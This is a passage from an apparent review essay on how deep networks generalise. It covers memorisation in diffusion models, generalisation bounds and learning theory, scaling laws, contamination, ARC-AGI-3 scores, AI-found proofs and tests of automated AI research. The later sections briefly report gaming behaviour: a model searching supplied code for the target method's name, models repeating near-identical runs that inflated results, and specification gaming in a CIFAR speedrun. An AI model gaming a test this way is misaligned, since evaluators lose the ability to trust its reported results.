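For a generator, generalisation can mean that its outputs follow the unseen distribution, that another network trained on different data produces the same outputs, or that its outputs are far from its training images. A generator can satisfy any one of these criteria and fail another:

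| Generator | Close to the distribution? | Agrees with a network trained on other data? | Far from its training images? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns random training images | Yes, by common measures | No | No |
| Returns its starting noise | No | Yes | Yes |
| Draws new faces but never anyone with glasses | No | Yes, if the other network has the same gap | Yes |

Marion and Wu observed the first case directly. They used the usual measure of closeness, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the features of generated and real images. In their runs, the FIDs to the training and test images stayed almost equal, even as the network went from generating new pictures to copying training images. The training and test images come from the same source, so generated images that are close to one set by this measure are also close to the other.

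Networks trained on separate samples can also produce similar outputs before they have learned the main structure of the data. Maillard and Goldt (2026), in *Memorisation, convergence and generalisation in generative models*, analysed this exactly for linear generators, which learn only how the coordinates of the data vary together. Suppose the data have one main pattern, with 1.5 times the variance of every other direction. Two generators trained on separate samples cannot identify this pattern until each has more than four examples per dimension. But the paper's formula gives their outputs from the same starting noise a cosine similarity of about 0.94 with four examples per dimension and no regularisation, because the similarity depends mostly on the many minor directions. Maillard and Goldt found a similar separation between agreement and learning the main patterns in the images from Kadkhodaie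 and colleagues' experiment, so the agreement there does not by itself show that the networks had learned the main structure of faces.

Test loss can keep improving while agreement between networks gets worse. Garnier-Brun, Biggio and colleagues (2026), in *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models*, trained 15 networks on separate sets of 1,024 CelebA faces. Outputs from the same noise became more alike at first, then drifted apart towards each network's own training images while the test loss was still falling. The one-third rule for detecting copies flagged fewer than 0.1% of the outputs. Stopping at the lowest test loss, which is standard practice, would therefore give a network whose outputs are already biased towards its training images, which matters if those images are private.

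Kaiser and Kollmann compared the errors that image generators trained on ImageNet made when removing noise from training images and from validation images. The relative gap between the two errors grew with training time and model size, and was widest at intermediate noise levels.

### Consequences for the three views

Much of this behaviour fits the view that deep networks generalise as ordinary statistical models do. Bonnaire and colleagues reproduced the delay between good denoising and memorisation in a regression on fixed random features, so learned features are not needed to explain it. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) studies how far kernel models can avoid the copying optimum in the same way. But this explanation relies on early stopping and on limits to what the network can represent, as in classical statistics, rather than on harmless interpolation.

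The evidence for learned features is mixed. Kamb and Ganguli's formula predicts the output of convolutional networks well by comparing raw pixels in small windows, much as a nearest-neighbour method would. The formula is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of the image and are where learned features could matter most. Garnier-Brun and colleagues propose that networks learn coarse features first, in much the same way from any sample, and depend more on individual images as they learn finer features.

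The view that scores do not reveal the learned rule applies especially to image generators. Researchers can at least compare two classifiers on inputs with known answers, but they cannot list every face a generator should be able to draw.

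## Whether theory can predict how well a network will generalise

An explanation of generalisation should also predict it. Developers can already estimate a trained network's population risk with a test set, so a theory has to do more, such as predict the error before training or explain why one network has a lower error than another.

### Measures that rank trained networks

Researchers have proposed many numbers, computed from a trained network and its training data, that should be lower for networks that generalise better. Some measure the norm, or overall size, of the weights. Others measure sharpness, which is how steeply the training loss curves upwards around the final weights. A solution with low sharpness is called flat. Still others use the margin, defined here as the amount by which the correct class outscores the others on the training examples.

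*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them* (Jiang et al., 2019) compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 convolutional networks. Several measures based on sharpness ranked the networks fairly well, while many based on norms did badly. But a ranking doesn't show how large a measure's errors are. Suppose three networks have test errors of 5%, 6% and 8%. A measure that assigns them values of 10, 30 and 20 puts two of the three pairs in the correct order, and so does one that assigns them 10, 30,000 and 20.

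Norms and sharpness can also change without changing the network's predictions. Suppose a network with weights (a, w) and input x outputs awx, and its training loss is ½(aw − 6)². The weights (2, 3) and (20, 0.3) give the same output for every input and have zero loss, but the sum of squared weights is 13 for the first pair and about 400 for the second. The sharpness, defined as the largest eigenvalue of the loss's second-derivative matrix, has the same two values.

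The path norm avoids this problem because it depends on the products of the weights along each path through the network, and here the only product is 6 in both cases. Zhang and Louis therefore chose it as a strong candidate for their stress tests. They trained ResNet-50 on between 100 and 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images and changed only the optimiser (plain gradient descent with momentum, or a variant called Adam) or the learning rate. These changes barely affected the test error, but they transformed the path norm:

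| Optimiser and learning rate | Typical path norm on small training sets | Change as the training set grows |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent with momentum, 0.01 | About 100,000 | Falls fairly steadily |
| Adam, 0.01 | About 0.1 | Rises and falls |
| Adam, 0.001 | 100,000 to 1,000,000 | Falls by a factor of about 10,000 |

As Zhang and Louis corrupted more labels, the path norm rose at one Adam learning rate and fell at another that differed by a factor of ten. A measure based on PAC-Bayes bounds was steadier, but it gave nearly identical values for MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10, even though the networks' errors on these datasets differ greatly.

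In linear regression, different training methods can select different solutions that fit the training data perfectly, and the same norm can grow with the sample size for one kind of solution and level off for another. This suggests that a norm measured after training partly reflects the choice of optimiser.

Zhang and Louis accept that a good measure should respond to the optimiser, since optimisers can change what a network learns. They object when a measure changes a lot while the test error and predictions stay almost the same. Stability alone is not enough either, because the number of parameters stays the same when the optimiser changes and gives no information about the change.

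The Gaussian-process bound described earlier ranked these datasets correctly. It depends on the probability that a network with random weights fits the training labels, so it cannot show how an optimiser affects generalisation. The correct ranking supports the view that deep networks generalise as ordinary statistical models do, at least on these small images.

### Why uniform convergence falls short

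Nagarajan and Kolter argued in 2019 that bounds based on uniform convergence may be unable to explain deep learning. Uniform convergence means that, for nearly every training sample, the training error is close to the population error for every rule in some set. The classical set, all the rules the network can represent, is far too large. Nagarajan and Kolter showed that the bounds can fail even with the most favourable set, which contains only the rules that training produces from typical samples.

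Their main example is a linear classifier, which the following numbers illustrate. The label y is +1 or −1. Each input has one strong feature, equal to 0.1y, and 40,000 weak features, which are independent random numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 0.01. After one gradient step from zero on 100 examples, the weights are proportional to Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ. For a new input, the strong feature adds 1 to the score of the correct class and the weak features add noise with a standard deviation of about 0.2, so the classifier is almost never wrong on new inputs. For a training input, the score is about 5, because the weights include that input's own weak features, whose squares add about 4.

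Reversing the sign of every weak feature in the training sample gives a mirrored sample that was exactly as likely as the original. The classifier's score on each mirrored example is about 1 − 4 = −3, so it gets all 100 wrong. Any collection of samples with a total probability above one half must contain a sample and its mirror image. Uniform convergence therefore cannot guarantee a gap much below 100 percentage points, even though the classifier generalises almost perfectly.

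The countable-hypothesis bound does not help here, even though it gives each rule its own margin. It relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits errors equally in both directions, so this classifier's margin must also cover the mirrored sample. One way around this is to prove a bound for a simpler classifier that uses only the strong feature.

Zhang and Louis also criticise compression bounds, which do something similar for networks. When they examined the bounds of Lotfi and colleagues, they found that the compressed network's training error was large and grew towards its test error as they added data, while the complexity term hardly changed. We may therefore learn more from the bound about the compression method than about why the original network generalises.

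The example shows that a linear model can generalise well even when a standard method of proof cannot guarantee that it will. Because the model is linear, the example doesn't distinguish deep networks from ordinary models.

### Following a single training run

*A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (Litman and Guo, 2026) follows the outputs of one network during training, rather than covering every rule at once. It uses the network's neural tangent kernel at the current weights, so the kernel changes as the features do.

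Let u be the list of the network's outputs on the training examples, q the list of its outputs on the test examples, and g the gradient of the training loss with respect to u. With very small steps,

du/dt = −K g and dq/dt = −K′ g

where K compares training inputs with one another and K′ compares test inputs with training inputs. The error pattern g affects both sets of outputs only by changing the weights. If a pattern causes no weight change at any point in training, it cannot affect any test prediction. Litman and Guo call the space of such patterns the reservoir, and the space of patterns along which training reduced the loss the signal channel.

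Suppose two identical training inputs have labels 1.3 and 0.9, and the true value is 1. The network must give both the same output, and 1.1 minimises the squared training loss. The shared error of 0.1 is in the signal channel and affects test predictions. The remaining errors, +0.2 and −0.2, cancel in every weight update and stay in the reservoir.

Training in small batches limits the damage from noise inside the signal channel. A real pattern pushes the weights the same way at every step, so its effect grows in proportion to training time T. The effect of random differences between batches grows only as √(ηT/b), where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. Training 100 times as long multiplies the first effect by 100 and the second by 10. Label noise also has a small steady effect because the network sees the same examples repeatedly. Under a stability assumption, this effect is at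 most on the order of T/√n for n training examples.

For squared loss, Litman and Guo then prove that movement on the training set determines movement on the test set:

q(T) − q(0) = A [u(T) − u(0)]

The matrix A depends on the training run. In the experiment, the test movements calculated with A had a correlation of 0.991 with the real ones and a relative error of 0.165. The change in the kernel peaked at 4.8 times the kernel's starting size and settled at 2.4 times, so the network was far from lazy training.

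Computing A requires the network's gradients at the test inputs throughout training, so this is not a forecast. Litman and Guo also construct two networks whose training runs are identical but whose predictions differ at an unseen input. Without an assumption about how smoothly a network's outputs vary between inputs, measurements on the training set cannot determine what it will predict elsewhere. This supports the view that the rule a network learned cannot be inferred from good scores.

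If the labels are a target function plus noise, y = f*(x) + ε, the theory splits the test error into four parts:

| | In the signal channel | In the reservoir |
|---|---|---|
| Target function | Learned and carried over to test inputs | Not learned, which causes bias |
| Label noise | Fitted, which disturbs test predictions | Not fitted, with no effect on test predictions |

The top-left part is less reassuring than it looks, because good generalisation depends on whether A suits the data, and the theorem doesn't establish that. For example, a network can memorise a list of birthdays, and A will then determine its wrong guesses about strangers' birthdays.

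The reservoir also explains less about interpolation than Litman and Guo suggest when they attribute benign overfitting to noise in it. The equations imply that training outputs never move along a reservoir direction, so noise there remains as training error. A network that fits every noisy label therefore has no noise left in the reservoir, and its fitted noise must be harmless for another reason, such as the near-cancellation described earlier for linear regression.

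The exact result assumes squared loss, very small steps and a network that is smooth in its weights. For cross-entropy, the equation has a remainder term. The result also needs a target function, f*, but this is less restrictive. If 70% of labellers call a comment hateful, f* can be 0.7 for that comment, and the noise is +0.3 or −0.7 depending on who labels it. But the noise is then large, and the network must still be able to learn f* from other examples.

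The same work led to a practical change to Adam. It updates a weight only if

μ² > σ²/(b − 1)

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of that weight's gradient across the examples in a batch. With μ = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, a batch of 17 fails the test (0.01 against 0.0156) and a batch of 65 passes (0.01 against 0.0039). On division modulo 97, a network trained this way reached 95% accuracy on unseen equations after 5,950 steps, compared with 29,450 for a standard version of Adam. When 30% of the training preferences were reversed, the new rule also raised a small language model's accuracy in judging preferences from 56.6% to 64.1%. These results support the rule more than the full theory, since the rule follows from asking whether a step computed from the other examples would also help the one left out.

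The theory explains generalisation in terms of bias and noise, as in ordinary regression, but its kernel changes, which allows for learned features.

### A separate bound for each network

Li and Xu (2026), in *Pointwise Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, return to bounds but give each trained network its own measure of complexity. For fully connected networks, their result has roughly the form

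test loss − training loss ≲ √( (1/n) Σ_l (d_l + d_(l−1)) r_(l−1) )

Here d_l is the width of layer l, and r_(l−1) is the effective dimension of the features entering it, roughly the number of directions in which those features vary appreciably. With 50,000 examples, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs contributes 0.04r to the sum after division by n. If r = 1,000, that layer alone makes the bound about 6.3, which is useless because an error rate can't exceed 1. If r = 1, that layer alone makes the bound about 0.2. These figures leave out constants and logarithmic factors.

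The bound can therefore be small for a very wide network if training compresses its features. In Li and Xu's experiments, the effective dimension fell during training, and larger networks often had lower overall complexity. In a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, most layers had an effective dimension close to zero.

Litman and Guo's matrix needs gradients at the test inputs. Li and Xu's main theorem has a similar limitation, because it uses features from the whole population as well as from the training set. Li and Xu also prove a version that needs only the training data, but it requires the training features to represent the important directions in the population well enough. Proving when this holds is an open problem.

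Random labels are a useful check on a bound, because a network that fits them on CIFAR-10 has a gap of about 90 percentage points between training and test accuracy, and any valid bound on its error must be at least that large. Göring and colleagues compared true and shuffled labels using a simpler count of features, and their results suggest that compressed features alone do not prove generalisation. The bound gives learned features a central role, as the second view does, but takes its effective dimension from the theory of linear and kernel regression.

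### Singular learning theory

Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory starts from how many settings of the weights fit the data well. It is Bayesian, so it averages over all plausible weights instead of following one training run. Its central quantity, the free energy, is minus the logarithm of the Bayesian evidence that Smith and Le used to distinguish true labels from random ones. For a large number of examples n,

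free energy ≈ nL + λ ln n

where L is the average training loss at the best weights and λ is the learning coefficient. In a regular model with d parameters, where every small change in the parameters changes the predictions, λ = d/2. The formula is then the Bayesian information criterion, a standard way to penalise complicated models.

In a neural network, λ can be much smaller than half the number of weights. Apart from logarithmic factors, the share of weight settings whose loss is within ε of the minimum shrinks as ε^λ. Suppose a model has two weights, each between −1 and 1. If the loss is w₁² + w₂², the settings with a loss below 0.0001 form a small disc that covers 0.008% of the square. If the loss is w₁²w₂², the loss is small whenever either weight is close enough to zero, and the settings below 0.0001 cover 5.6% of the square. The first loss has λ = 1, which is half the number of weights,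 and the second has λ = 1/2. The points where the second loss is zero form two lines, and the place where they cross is a singularity, which gives the theory its name.

There are many ways for weights in a large network to have no effect on its output. For example, if a hidden unit has 1,000 incoming weights and all its outgoing weights are zero, the incoming weights can take any value without changing the output. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, an introduction to the theory, describes training as a choice between such regions of weight space, where a region that fits the data better may have more effective parameters.

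Suppose one region has an average loss 0.01 higher than another but a λ that is 10 lower. The free energies are equal when 0.01n = 10 ln n, or at about 9,100 examples. Bayesian learning favours the simpler region below that number and the better-fitting region above it. A gradual increase in data can therefore suddenly change which region is favoured.

The theory also predicts that if the model can represent the true distribution, the expected loss of Bayesian predictions is about λ/n above its minimum. With n = 50,000 examples and λ = 500, that is 0.01 nats. Replacing λ with half the parameter count of a network with a million weights would give 10 nats, which is far too pessimistic.

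The introduction lists several objections to the theory it presents. The biggest is that results about Bayesian inference may not apply to stochastic gradient descent, which may not reach the regions that a Bayesian learner would favour. The standard results also assume that some setting of the weights reproduces the true distribution exactly, which is never the case for real models, and the theory's "generalisation error" is not quite the quantity that practitioners measure. Finally, λ is very hard to calculate for realistic networks, and the experiments that the introduction cites in support of the theory used small toy models.

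Like Wilson's account, singular learning theory attributes generalisation to the large volume of simple solutions, so it mainly supports the view of networks as ordinary statistical models. But it doesn't explain why photographs and text have good solutions with a small λ.

### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues want a theory of deep learning, which they call learning mechanics, that would predict average behaviour and broad statistics of training, whereas classical theory guarantees results in the worst case. They compare this to physics, where the pressure of a gas can be predicted without following each molecule. They see singular learning theory as having the same goal but using different tools.

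If the loss is a quadratic curve with sharpness s, a gradient step with learning rate η multiplies the weights' displacement from the minimum by 1 − ηs. When η is 0.1, this factor is −0.9 at s = 19, so each step overshoots the minimum but ends closer to it. At s = 21 the factor is −1.1, so each step ends further away. In real networks trained on the full dataset at each step, sharpness often rises to about 2/η, the boundary between these two cases, and then stays near it. Recent theory explains much of this behaviour and closely predicts the path of the weights.

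Another result gives rules for scaling the learning rate and starting weights as a network becomes wider, so developers can find a good learning rate on a small model and use it on a large one. But both results concern training rather than generalisation. Simon and colleagues list the link between sharpness and generalisation as an open question, so the better theory of sharpness does not yet justify ranking networks by their sharpness.

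Their ten open directions include several other gaps at the centre of this subject:

- a solvable model of networks that are both deep and nonlinear
- a theory of the structure in natural data
- a precise notion of the simplicity that training favours, if there is one
- a mathematical definition of the features networks learn
- an explanation of why some optimisers work better than others

They also ask whether finite networks are best understood as approximations to infinitely large ones. Many theorists assume so, which implies that limited size usually makes performance worse. Vyas and colleagues' experiments with very wide networks show that this cannot hold for every way of taking the infinite limit. Simon and colleagues favour the scaling in which features keep changing during training.

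The record so far justifies only moderate optimism about theory. Much of the theory explains patterns that experimenters had already found, and its clearest practical success, the scaling of learning rates, can also be reached by trial and error or simpler arguments. Sceptics can also point out that theorists have spent decades on the problem. Simon and colleagues reply that deep learning's practical success is recent, that experiments are now precise and easy to run, and that partial theories can be useful before a complete one exists. However, a theory of average behaviour would not identify the algorithm inside a particular network or show whether that network is safe to use.

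### Scaling laws as predictions

The most successful forecasts of generalisation are empirical. Within a family of similar models, test loss falls roughly as a power of the amount of data, the number of parameters or the amount of computation. Suppose the loss above its unavoidable minimum is 1.0 with one million examples and 0.8 with four million. If each further fourfold increase also multiplies this excess loss by 0.8, it will be 0.64 with 16 million examples and 0.51 with 64 million. Developers can estimate such a curve from small training runs and use it to predict a model's loss before training it.

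This extrapolates the curve but does not explain it. A theory would have to predict the exponent, here 0.16, from the data and the network before anyone measured it. Proposed explanations include the number of dimensions in which the data vary and power laws in the patterns to be learned. The exponent may also depend on the architecture and optimiser. According to Simon and colleagues, no existing theory can reliably predict exponents across realistic settings, despite recent progress.

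The existence of scaling laws is not evidence for either of the first two views over the other, since regression on fixed features can also follow a power law. Exponents can be more informative. In Vyas and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary network had a higher exponent, which is evidence that learned features mattered on that task. But a scaling law predicts only the average loss, so it does not answer the third view's objection.

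## Whether large models generalise beyond their training data

A scaling law predicts a model's loss on text similar to its training data. But the public argument about large models is mostly about whether they can handle problems unlike anything in their training data or can only recombine what that data contains.

The view that large models only recombine their training data is closer than it sounds to the view that they generalise beyond it, because recombination is itself a form of generalisation, known as compositional generalisation. If a proof needs ten steps, and each could be any of 1,000 known techniques, there are 10³⁰ possible sequences, nearly all of them useless. A system that finds a working sequence has done more than repeat its training data, even if it has seen every technique before. So the dispute is largely about how big the familiar pieces are. Outsiders can rarely check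 this, because developers train on much of the internet and on other material that they keep secret.

### Contamination

Contamination means that test questions, or close copies of them, were in the training data. Suppose a model can solve 60% of problems of a certain kind and has memorised the answers to a fifth of the test. It will score 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 68%, and the score alone doesn't show that eight points came from memory. Usually only the developer can search the training data for the test questions, and a search finds exact copies but can miss paraphrases and translations.

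A benchmark can also lose its value without its questions leaking. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) warns that even carefully built sets of fixed questions become open to overfitting as developers collect training data aimed at them. The model has then trained on the same type of question, even though it hasn't seen the test questions themselves.

Newly written problems avoid contamination until someone publishes them. Altered versions of known problems help to distinguish a learned method from a remembered answer, because the usual solution is wrong once a key condition changes. Private test sets keep questions off the internet, though a company may still receive them when its model takes the test. In interactive tasks, each step depends on the model's earlier actions, so there are no fixed answers to copy. A model could still memorise the winning moves of a game it had seen before, so the games must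 also be new.

### Learning unfamiliar games

ARC-AGI-3 is a test of abstract, turn-based games without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and then plan. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reports in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that about 500 members of the public tried the games beforehand and that people can solve all of them. The human baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who completed it. Counting actions brings the test close to Chollet's definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, since each action gives the player a little more experience of the game.

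Frontier models scored under 1% when the test came out in March 2026. In September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard set-up and 99.9% on a set-up adapted to OpenAI's models. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%, also on the adapted set-up.

The two set-ups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. In the adapted one, it also keeps its hidden reasoning from one request to the next, and the software condenses long histories. GPT-6 Astra's scores show how much this matters:

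| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Adapted set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* attributes the higher score to the harness, meaning the software around the model. The harness does explain the difference between the scores, but the features that ARC Prize describes stop the model from losing its own work and do not give it the rules of any game. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored only 7.8% on the official set-up, which discarded its reasoning after every action. The standard score is better for comparing companies' models under equal conditions, while the adapted score is better evidence of what the whole system can learn.

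On the adapted set-up, GPT-6 Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than AI. But the action count covers only experience within the game, not any practice on similar games during training, which Chollet's definition would take into account. ARC Prize also notes that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike much of the real world, and does not claim that Astra has general intelligence.

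Models that score similarly on fixed puzzles can score very differently on the ARC-AGI-3 games. On ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from a few examples, Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize lists Inkling at 2.55% and Sonnet at 72.44%. Inkling's low score could be due to training aimed at the older puzzles, weak memory, or difficulty with long tasks.

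### Easy questions asked again and again

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model can do something easy every time, whereas ARC-AGI-3 tests whether it can learn something new. The exam's 544 questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. One question is how many mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers, all at Google, wrote the questions between May and July 2026, before the release of 16 of the 18 models they tested. They kept 432 of the questions private.

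Each model answered every question six times. The strictest measure is the probability of getting all four questions in a family right on four tries each, or 16 correct answers. Suppose a model gets one question right five times out of six. Its single-try accuracy is 83%, but only five of the 15 ways to pick four of the six answers leave out the wrong one, so its chance of four correct answers is 33%. The family's score is the product of these chances for its four questions.

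The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the strict measure. Much of the drop comes from the scoring rule, because one error in 16 answers fails the whole family. If GPT-6.2 Astra's 2.2% of errors had been spread randomly, it would have passed about 70% of families. It passed 92.4%, because its errors were concentrated on a few questions it nearly always got wrong.

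This tests robustness, meaning generalisation across small changes to a question. Failing one question only weakly predicted failing its variants, whereas a model that lacked the ability would be expected to fail them together. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passed 80.5% of the four-question families, and would have passed 77.4% if its failures within each family had been unrelated. So the models usually had the skill but failed to apply it in particular cases, and different models often failed in the same ones. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant.

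About 73% of wrong answers came from misreading images, such as miscounting objects. In another 8%, the model solved the familiar version of a puzzle or accepted a false premise, the clearest sign that it was relying on remembered patterns. These shares are approximate because an AI model classified the errors.

The exam does not show that people are more reliable. Individual people were right 90.8% of the time on the original questions that stayed in the test, less often than the best models, and nobody asked them to answer the variants or to answer the same question again. The percentages also don't describe easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had got wrong.

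### Proofs that did not exist before

No one had proved the local smoothing conjecture in full before October 2026, so a complete proof could not have been in any model's training data. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, says roughly that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time. Mathematicians proved the two-dimensional case in 2019. OpenAI's models proved the conjecture in every dimension on 18 October 2026, and the next day OpenAI had a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. The result also settles two other well-known problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture.

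The proof rules out simple retrieval but leaves open how much of the argument was new. The Chinese news report *OpenAI announces three major scientific breakthroughs* (Yang, 2026) says that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation, which suggests more than a rearrangement of known results. Other cases look more derivative. *On OpenAI's sloppiness in citations* says that a passage in an OpenAI text closely resembles part of a 2016 paper that OpenAI did not cite. Even experts may find it hard to judge how new a proof's technique is. *PriorProof* (2026), which proposes a way to measure this, had to screen its raters after one of the four spent about seven seconds on comparisons designed to take at least 90.

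OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes the company's new manuscripts as "a form of raw research data" that experts still have to turn into understanding. This description concerns how well people understand the proofs, not whether the proofs are correct.

A proof also shows only that a model succeeded once, while population risk measures average performance. OpenAI used roughly 10,000 agents and spent millions of dollars on its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). When a computer can check the answer, a low success rate may be enough. If each attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working, 10,000 independent attempts will almost certainly include a success. People may also supply part of the novelty. The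 mathematician Tristan Buckmaster publicly questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned about from his work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic.

Zvi argues in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems* that older models could have found some of Astra's proofs if someone had asked, and quotes a report that two older models later proved one of the ten results in ordinary chats. This is weaker evidence of ability than a first proof, because knowing that a problem has a solution is itself a hint. OpenAI's disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, a problem about equal distances between points, is better evidence that the ability came from broad training, since OpenAI says it came from a general-purpose model and not one trained specifically for mathematics.

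### Inventing a training method

Research on AI itself gives a less favourable picture. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to invent a training method as good as a recent human one. The human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), trains a model on feedback from its own mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper, and each had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access.

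Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after allowing for slower training, and it seems to be copied from earlier methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which inflated their results. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of one point, the best of ten identical runs will average about 1.5 points above the mean.

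Contamination affected the newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, but it had probably trained on the SDPO paper, and it searched the code it was given for the name "SDPO". Even so, it did not match the original result. A model that already knows an idea can still fail to carry it out, which makes the experiment harder to interpret as a test of novelty. The test also used only one human method, which had already succeeded, so it does not show how often human researchers would have found something as good in the same time.

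A broader test has since given a similar result. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 AI development tasks contributed by about 60 researchers. Hidden tests measured how much of the gap between a working baseline and a perfect score each model closed. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, but no model averaged more than 6.2% on pretraining tasks. A perfect score may be unattainable on some tasks, so 29.7% does not mean that Astra is 30% as good as a human researcher.

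Models can still make useful discoveries by applying a known idea in a new setting. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* describes attempts to train a network to 94% accuracy on CIFAR as fast as possible. In four of five runs, Fable started training on smaller images and enlarged them later. This trick was standard in similar contests on ImageNet but absent from the public CIFAR entries.

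### Comparison with human learning

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist of OpenAI, said in Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever* that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people." He thinks today's models are like a student of competitive programming who practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique. Most people would expect a better career for a student who also did very well but had practised for only 100 hours.

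One reply is that childhood and evolution also give people a long training. Sutskever accepts this for vision and movement, which mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. But people also learn mathematics and programming from few examples, and these are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for them. He concludes that people probably have a better learning method, though he allows that human neurons may do more computation than we think. Days later, he clarified that scaling would keep bringing improvements but that "something important" would still be missing (The Decoder, 2025).

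Later results have weakened the claim for finished models. GPT-6 Astra learned most ARC-AGI-3 levels in fewer actions than the typical successful player. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 were the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs of a board game. People also make systematic errors. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), people who retried everyday reasoning questions they had got wrong gave answers moderately consistent with their first ones, so the mistakes were not all random slips.

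Sutskever's main point concerns how much data it takes to produce such a model, and these results don't refute it. A model can learn a new game quickly after training on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. Whether that is efficient depends on whether the earlier training is counted. If it is, a fair comparison with people must also quantify what they inherit from evolution, and nobody knows how to do that.

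### From checkable tasks to uncheckable ones

Much recent training uses reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a program can check. Many valuable tasks, such as choosing a research question or judging whether a design is elegant, have no such check. Carrying skills from checkable problems to these tasks is generalisation under a shift of task. One could test this cleanly by training only one of two copies of a model on checkable problems, then having judges compare the copies' work on uncheckable tasks without knowing which copy produced it.

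Comparisons between finished models give less direct evidence, and much of it suggests that transfer is limited. In the study by Ni and colleagues described earlier, models trained to reason towards checkable answers were usually worse than comparable chat models at predicting how people would disagree. That task has measurable answers, but no single right label for each item. However, emergent misalignment shows that the effects of narrow training can spread widely, so transfer is not always limited.

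*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article from AI as Normal Technology, discusses "shadow evaluations", in which an agent works on the central question of a good paper that is not yet public. It concludes that agents still lack the creativity and judgement needed for open-ended research, though more targeted training might help.

Models can also fall short on ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of its employees, not even the two that ranked highest on its index of AI capabilities. One possible reason is that what models learn in training transfers poorly to new tasks. Sutskever suggests another, that companies choose their reinforcement learning tasks with the benchmarks in mind, so scores rise faster than the abilities they are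 meant to measure.
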